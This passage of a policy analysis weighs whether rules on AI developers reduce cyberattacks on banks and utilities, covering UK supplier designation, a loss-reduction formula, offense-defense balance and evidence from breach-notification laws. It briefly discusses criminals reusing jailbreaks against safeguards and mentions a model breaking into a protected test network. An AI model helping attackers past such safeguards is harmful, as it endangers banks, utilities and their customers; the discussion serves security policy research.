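AI companies are becoming suppliers of this kind. A Bank of England and FCA survey found third-party AI in 53% of high-materiality systems at British financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). In January, the Treasury Committee recommended that the government designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties*). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the nine British designations. Google and Microsoft also develop models, but a bank's use of those models would fall under the regime only if the regulators counted that use among the systemic services.

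Bank rules and AI rules address different dangers from the same AI company. Bank supervisors mainly worry that the company's service could fail or that an intruder could use it to reach the bank. Rules on AI developers focus more on criminals using the model to attack others. Designating Anthropic as a critical supplier would therefore make it prepare for outages that affect its banking customers, but wouldn't necessarily require stronger refusals or account bans.

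Designation could still help with misuse if it got information to banks sooner. Suppose an AI developer discovers that thieves have stolen a bank's API key, or that its model can break a widely used payment program. California's SB 53 doesn't require the developer to warn banks about either. Financial regulators could require a designated developer to tell the affected banks within hours. The developer would need a secure way to do this, because a detailed warning about an unpatched flaw would also be useful to attackers.

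The British government may gain a more direct power. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed a clause in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If Parliament passes the clause, officials could test a developer's model for hacking ability while financial regulators check the bank services that depend on that model. But a foreign developer might resist inspection, and cutting off its service could also hurt British banks.

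Bank supervisors can't themselves deliver the safe model release that Bailey called for. He also warned that many countries have no systems to manage the deployment of advanced models, Seers reports for Reuters. Bank supervisors also have no power to make an AI developer give a bank access to a restricted model. JPMorganChase had access to Mythos Preview from the start, but eurozone banks were still excluded from some restricted models in July, when the ECB told them to strengthen their defenses, according to Cyprus Mail's *ECB gives eurozone banks four months to counter AI cyber threats* (2026).

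Wider access would also make banks more dependent on AI models. The British and European authorities encourage banks to consider AI-enabled defenses, which can keep pace with fast attacks. But if most banks used the same model to sort their security alerts, an outage or an export order like the one in June could slow all their responses at once. Banks that rely on such a model should regularly practice working without it.

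## How strong is the link from AI rules to fewer successful attacks?

Nobody has publicly shown that a rule on AI developers prevented an attack on a power grid or a bank. Anthropic has banned attackers' accounts and warned their victims, but it did so voluntarily, and outsiders don't know what most of those attackers did next. Sceptics think the evidence is missing because the rules have little effect, while supporters reply that the rules are new and that prevented attacks are hard to observe.

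### Why the link may be weak

Much of the sceptical case rests on how intruders get in. *Sovereign by necessity?* holds that basic security failings still account for most successful intrusions, and that the AI campaigns observed so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. It concludes that AI "does not yet create access where cyber-hygiene is sound". If so, a power company can make itself safer from every attacker by fixing these failings, which a rule on AI developers would not do. But the paper appeared before GPT-6 Astra took over AISI's better-protected Zero Energy network, so its conclusion is less reliable for future attacks than for past ones.

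The Mercatus Center points out that the infrastructure attacks worrying Congress in the early 2020s were cyber risks, not AI risks. In 2021, for example, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, causing queues at petrol stations and higher prices. They got in with a stolen password for an account with no second login factor, so an AI model's refusal to help would not have stopped them.

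Capable states may not need a model that American rules cover. According to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a July 2026 report from the US think tank CSIS, by most assessments China either already has models with abilities similar to Mythos's or will have them in slightly less than a year. Tews expects other states and rich criminal groups to be working on the same abilities, and warns that withholding one company's model could create "false comfort". A government that believed it had dealt with the danger might put off replacing old software, which is slower and more expensive.

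CSIS accepts most of the facts behind these arguments against developer rules, but it still supports a 30-day government review of models before release. One of its reasons is that officials need to know what a model can do before they can tell defenders what to fix.

### Cheaper attacks, delays and missing records

Past attacks are a poor guide to future risk if AI changes who is able to attack. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a shortage of skilled attackers has limited the number of attacks, since there are plenty of vulnerable targets. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Many poorly protected companies have escaped so far because attacking them wasn't worth a skilled person's time.

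Suppose a criminal has a 5% chance of extorting $100,000 from a small utility. An attempt brings in $5,000 on average, so it loses money if it takes $8,000 of skilled labour but makes money if AI cuts the cost to $1,000. A safeguard that takes $5,000 of work to defeat raises the cost to $6,000 and makes the attack unprofitable again, even though the criminal could get past the safeguard. But if the criminal can use the same jailbreak to attack 100 utilities, it adds only $50 to the cost of each attack. Developers therefore have to fix jailbreaks and ban accounts before criminals can reuse them many times.

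In this example, the criminal can use a familiar weakness, such as default passwords. An AI that tries them at 10,000 companies instead of 100 can do far more harm. The sceptics can therefore be right about how intruders get in and still underestimate how much AI adds to the harm.

Delay is also worth something, because some targets will have fixed their systems before attackers get an equally good open-weight model.

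The lack of recorded cases in which AI rules prevented an attack is weak evidence against the rules, because a criminal who gives up after an AI model refuses to help doesn't tell anyone, and the intended victim never learns of the plan. It isn't evidence for the rules either, since there would also be no such cases if the rules didn't work.

### Putting numbers on the chain

A simple formula shows how the conditions for a useful developer rule combine:

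Reduction in expected loss = *a* × *m* × *b* × (1 − *s*)

- *a* is the share of expected loss that comes from attacks that depend on AI.
- *m* is the share of that loss that comes from attackers using models the rule covers.
- *b* is the share of their attacks, measured by loss, that the rule blocks.
- *s* is the share of the blocked loss that returns because attackers switch to another tool.

All the values below are invented.

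| | Pessimistic case | Optimistic case |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, depends on AI | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| *m*, uses a covered model | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| *b*, blocked | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| *s*, returns through switching | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Reduction in expected loss | 3.6% | 31% |

Suppose attacks would otherwise cost $1 billion a year. In the pessimistic case, $400 million of this depends on AI, and $200 million involves covered models. The rule blocks attacks that would have cost $120 million, but attackers still cause $84 million of that damage by switching to other means, so the rule saves $36 million. In the optimistic case, it saves about $314 million. None of the values looks extreme, but the two results differ almost ninefold because the differences at each step multiply.

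Any harm to defenders has to be subtracted from the benefit. If safeguards and access limits hamper security work enough to add losses equal to 4% of the original total, the rule slightly increases losses in the pessimistic case but still cuts them by about 27% in the optimistic case.

A rule on operators that covers companies responsible for 60% of the expected loss and cuts their losses by a quarter would reduce the total by 15%, whatever tool the attackers use. In the pessimistic case, the developer rule would reduce the total by at most 12%, even if nobody switched tools. In the optimistic case, it would cut losses by more than the operator rule unless about two-thirds of the blocked loss returned. If the two rules work independently, together they cut losses by 18% in the pessimistic case and 42% in the optimistic one.

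The formula measures losses rather than the number of attackers, which matters if a few states could cause most of the damage. If states account for 70% of the expected loss and the developer rule reduces that part by only 1%, then even a 31% reduction in the loss from all other attackers would lower the total by only about 10%.

The value of *s* depends on how many attackers eventually use a substitute and how long that substitute takes to appear. In a one-year calculation, an attacker who switches after six months counts as about half a switch.

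Evidence for these values is uneven.

| Value | What is known | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, depends on AI | The NCSC sees more attacks that use AI, but a criminal who uses AI may not need it | Mostly a guess |
| *m*, uses a covered model | Attackers use both hosted and open-weight models, and each provider sees only its own customers | Mostly a guess |
| *b*, blocked | Many tests measure how often safeguards fail, but few cover a whole attack by a persistent group | Some evidence |
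| *s*, returns through switching | Tests show when a comparable open-weight model appears, not how many attackers adopt it | Some evidence on timing, a guess on numbers |
| Harm to defenders | Developers publish some figures on blocked security work, but not on the attacks that result | Mostly a guess |
| Operator rule's effect | Legal texts show whom a rule covers, and a few studies suggest that basic precautions work | Some evidence, but not for a cut of exactly a quarter |

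### Who gains when both sides have AI?

Researchers use the term "offense-defense balance" for the relative cost of successful attack and defense. Andrew Lohn's *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can also refer to how likely states are to attack, how much damage attacks cause, or how difficult they are. These measures can move in different directions. For example, AI might make it easier to enter a bank's network while better backups make each intrusion less damaging.

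Murphy and Stone summarise an influential 2019 result by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe. Extra investment by both attackers and defenders tends to help attackers when both sides invest little, but defenders when both already invest a lot. This is because attackers benefit only from software flaws that they find and the defender misses.

| Chance that the attacker finds each flaw | Chance that the defender finds and fixes it | Flaws the attacker can use, on average |
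|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

In the first three rows, both sides improve together. The attacker gains at first, but the defender then starts to run out of flaws to fix. This favours defenders in the long run, but only if the program stays the same and they fix what they find. Companies keep adding software, and even a patch can introduce a new flaw.

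The last row represents what Murphy and Stone call "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff and install patches slowly. They may have reasonably judged that nobody would bother to attack them. Murphy and Stone expect many of them to invest more only after suffering serious damage. Customers bear part of that damage, so a company may spend too little even when it understands the danger. Small power companies and banks are often trailing-edge organizations.

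*Sovereign by necessity?* draws a similar conclusion from the work of Rebecca Slayton, who argues that the balance depends on what it costs each organisation to build and manage its own skills. A bank with a large security team may gain from AI while a small utility falls further behind. The paper also cites an IBM survey in which organisations that used AI and automation extensively for security had breaches that cost over $2 million less on average. Those organisations may have been better run in other ways, so AI may not account for the whole difference.

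CSIS is optimistic about AI-enabled defense but expects a period of "severe vulnerability" before organisations fully adopt it. The best results so far come mostly from controlled or pilot settings. A rule on AI developers that slows attackers during this period could help, but only if organisations use the time to put these defenses in place.

Larry Clinton, president of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, argues that small infrastructure operators are willing to improve security but lack the money, and proposes grants, tax incentives and shared costs. If he is right, a new security requirement without funding would mostly lead to violations. Combining a developer rule with funded repairs could achieve more than the separate estimates suggest, because operators could use the delay created by the rule to fix more of their systems.

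Murphy and Stone also mention that AI may weaken one deterrent, the risk of being identified. Investigators have identified many attackers from habits such as reusing malware or writing exploits in a particular way. Code written by a widely used AI model may contain fewer such clues. A provider's account records could replace some of the missing clues, which gives hosted models an advantage for law enforcement even when their safeguards fail to block an attack.

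### Do security laws work at all?

Older cybersecurity laws offer the best evidence of what new ones might do. Between 2003 and 2018, every American state passed a law requiring organisations to tell people when a breach exposed their personal data. Because the states acted at different times, researchers could compare those that had a law with those that didn't yet. For example, if identity theft rose by 10% in states with a new law and by 16% in the others over the same period, the law may have prevented the difference. This method, called difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would have followed the same trend without the law.

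Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 and found that disclosure laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1% on average. A late draft by Romanosky and colleagues covers 50 states over 16 half-year periods and accounts for differences in income, unemployment, population and other fraud. Its estimate is 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7% to 9.8%. The laws probably helped, but the effect may have been quite small. An earlier draft, quoted in the blog post *Data Breach Disclosure Laws Are Not so Effective in Reducing Identity Theft* (2008), found no statistically significant effect.

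Disclosing data breaches can reduce identity theft by prompting customers to close accounts or watch for fraud, and by pushing companies to improve their security to avoid embarrassment. The late draft found some evidence of an effect within the first year but little sign that it grew. This fits customers reacting quickly better than companies slowly investing in security. That is discouraging for infrastructure, because households can freeze their credit after a data breach but have no similar way to prevent a blackout.

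Vaaler and Greenwood (2023), in *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, studied breaches directly and found no decrease in their number or size from 2005 to 2019. They did find less identity theft in the early years, much as Romanosky and colleagues had, but no significant change over the full period. Romanosky and colleagues had warned that breach counts like these can mislead, because a disclosure law makes companies report breaches they would once have hidden. The recorded number can then stay level while the true number falls. Increased reporting is less able to explain the lack of a lasting effect on identity theft.

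Differences between the laws may explain some of the disagreement. Kesari (2024), in *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?*, compared each state with a "synthetic" state, a weighted mix of other states with a similar earlier trend in identity theft. Basic disclosure duties and victims' rights to sue each reduced identity-theft reports by about 3% to 5%. Requiring companies to notify state regulators reduced them by about 10%. Laws that also required disclosure of low-risk breaches increased identity-theft reports by about 5%.

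Kesari's results suggest that AI developers' incident reports will help more if they go to an agency that can act on them. Publication alone may help less. Aalto University's *Companies disclose more on cybersecurity but markets remain indifferent* describes a study of American cybersecurity disclosure rules. The study found better internal documentation but no reaction from investors or stock analysts. An AI company that publishes an alarming risk summary may likewise face little shareholder pressure.

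### Do the precautions themselves work?

Rules for operators usually require particular protections, so their effect depends on whether those protections prevent attacks. Simple comparisons of companies with more and less protection are misleading because companies often buy protection after an attack. The best-protected companies can then appear to suffer the most incidents.

Gandal, Moore and colleagues, in *Empirically Evaluating the Effect of Security Precautions on Cyber Incidents*, tried to solve this problem with a survey. They studied 993 Israeli companies that knew about government security guidance issued in 2017, well before the incidents in the survey. Companies that had fully followed the guidance used more precautions. The researchers used compliance with the guidance as an instrumental variable, treating it as a source of variation in precautions that later incidents hadn't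 caused.

One survey-based estimate is that adopting six basic precautions, including two-factor authentication and regular updates, cuts the chance of an incident from 80% to 42% for the riskiest companies. These were large, had high revenues, and used online sales and cloud services. For a similar group, having 18 of the survey's 20 precautions instead of 13 cut the estimated chance from 81% to 58%.

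The direct difference between the companies was much smaller. Of those that fully followed the guidance, 42% reported an incident, compared with 49% of the rest, and those following it used only about one more precaution on average. After adjusting for factors such as size and industry, the method attributes the difference in incidents to the extra precautions. If companies that followed the guidance were also more careful in ways the survey didn't count, the estimate is too high. The survey also counted attempted attacks that staff had to handle as incidents, and it left out finance. The study is encouraging evidence for basic precautions, but it can't show how many successful attacks on banks they would prevent.

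For banks, there is better evidence that supervision changes spending. Abidi, Gambacorta and colleagues (2025), in *Disciplining Digital Risk*, studied the European Central Bank's 2024 test of recovery from a cyberattack. Some banks had spent less on cybersecurity than their characteristics would predict. After the ECB announced the test, these banks increased their spending by 34% relative to the others. The low spenders that supervisors examined most closely increased it by a further 57%.

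The ECB kept each bank's results secret and said the test wouldn't directly affect capital requirements, so close scrutiny alone seems to have changed the banks' behaviour. Banks with unusually low spending in 2020 and 2021 might have caught up anyway, but the researchers found no similar effect when they tested other periods. They didn't measure whether the extra money prevented attacks or shortened outages.

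*A Quantitative Study Assessing the Impact of Financial Sector Safeguards Rules* (Dinerman, 2024) used data from 2005 to 2020 to compare American financial companies, which had to follow federal security rules, with companies in other industries. It found statistically significant differences in the likelihood and severity of breaches. Dinerman concludes, with caveats, that regulation is a feasible way to improve security. But financial companies also differ from others in wealth, technology and appeal to thieves, so the rules may not explain the whole difference.

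Together, these studies make it plausible that well-designed rules for operators have a modest benefit. They don't establish the invented 25% cut, and none of them measures blackouts or halted payments.

### What data would settle the question?

Counting reported attacks before and after an AI law would not be enough, because reporting rules change the count. Bloomberg Law's *Companies’ Reporting of Cyber Incidents in EU Jumped in 2025* (2026) describes a 22% rise in the average number of data breaches reported each day, which the law firm DLA Piper attributed partly to new disclosure laws. In the United States, public companies have had a special code for filings about serious cyber incidents since December 2023. *Grounded Event Extraction from SEC 8-K Filings with a Fine-Grained Taxonomy* (2026) used the text of filings to find 309 about cyber incidents, of which only 48 carried the code.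 Some of the others were filed before the code existed, but even after it was introduced, about two-thirds of such filings used a different one. A count based only on the code would therefore show no incidents before December 2023 and only a minority of them afterwards.

Researchers therefore need a definition of an attack that stays the same when the law changes. Power companies and banks could report a few standard facts about each serious attempt, including failed ones:

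- how the intruder got in, and how far they got
- whether investigators found evidence of AI, and how sure they are
- which model the attacker used, if anyone can tell
- how long any outage lasted and what it cost

Decoy servers can provide a second measure, since they record attacks whether or not companies must report them. They would show whether attempts became less frequent or less skilled after a developer strengthened its safeguards, but not whether real companies suffered less damage.

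Finding a comparison group is also harder for an AI law than for a breach-disclosure law. A breach-disclosure law could give residents of California a right to notification that residents of Ohio lacked, but if California makes a developer improve its safeguards, attackers everywhere may face them. Researchers could instead compare types of attack. If a developer blocked help with writing exploits but not with ordinary phishing messages, and exploit-based attacks then fell relative to phishing, the safeguard would be a plausible cause.

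The June 2026 shutdown of Anthropic's strongest models is a weak natural experiment, even though access disappeared overnight. Anthropic had found no malicious hacking with those models, so attacks might not have fallen even if model restrictions can work. A sudden change to a model that attackers often misuse would be a better test.

Measuring switching would require AI companies to share records of banned groups with an agency or research body that could protect those records. Researchers could then see how many groups appeared at another provider, how long they took, and whether their attacks became less effective. Groups that moved to open-weight models would be harder to follow, but researchers could identify some of them by the malware and servers they reused.

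Trusted access is easier to test. If more small utilities applied than a programme could admit at once, a lottery could decide who got the tools first, and researchers could compare those utilities with the ones still waiting. But if they counted only intrusions, they would need about 3,200 utilities in each group to detect a fall from 10% to 8% in the share breached each year, using the usual statistical standards. The United States has only about 2,800 rural and municipal utilities. Researchers could learn more from a smaller trial by measuring how quickly each utility fixed serious flaws, or how far a hired tester got into its network.

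Clinton wants cybersecurity regulations to expire if they fail a cost-benefit test. This would remove some useless rules, but it could also remove a useful rule whose benefit was too small to detect. A developer rule that prevented 3.6% of losses might well fail the test, because losses from large attacks vary far more than that from year to year. A government that wants an expiry date should therefore start collecting comparable data before the rule takes effect and decide in advance how large a benefit it expects to be able to measure.
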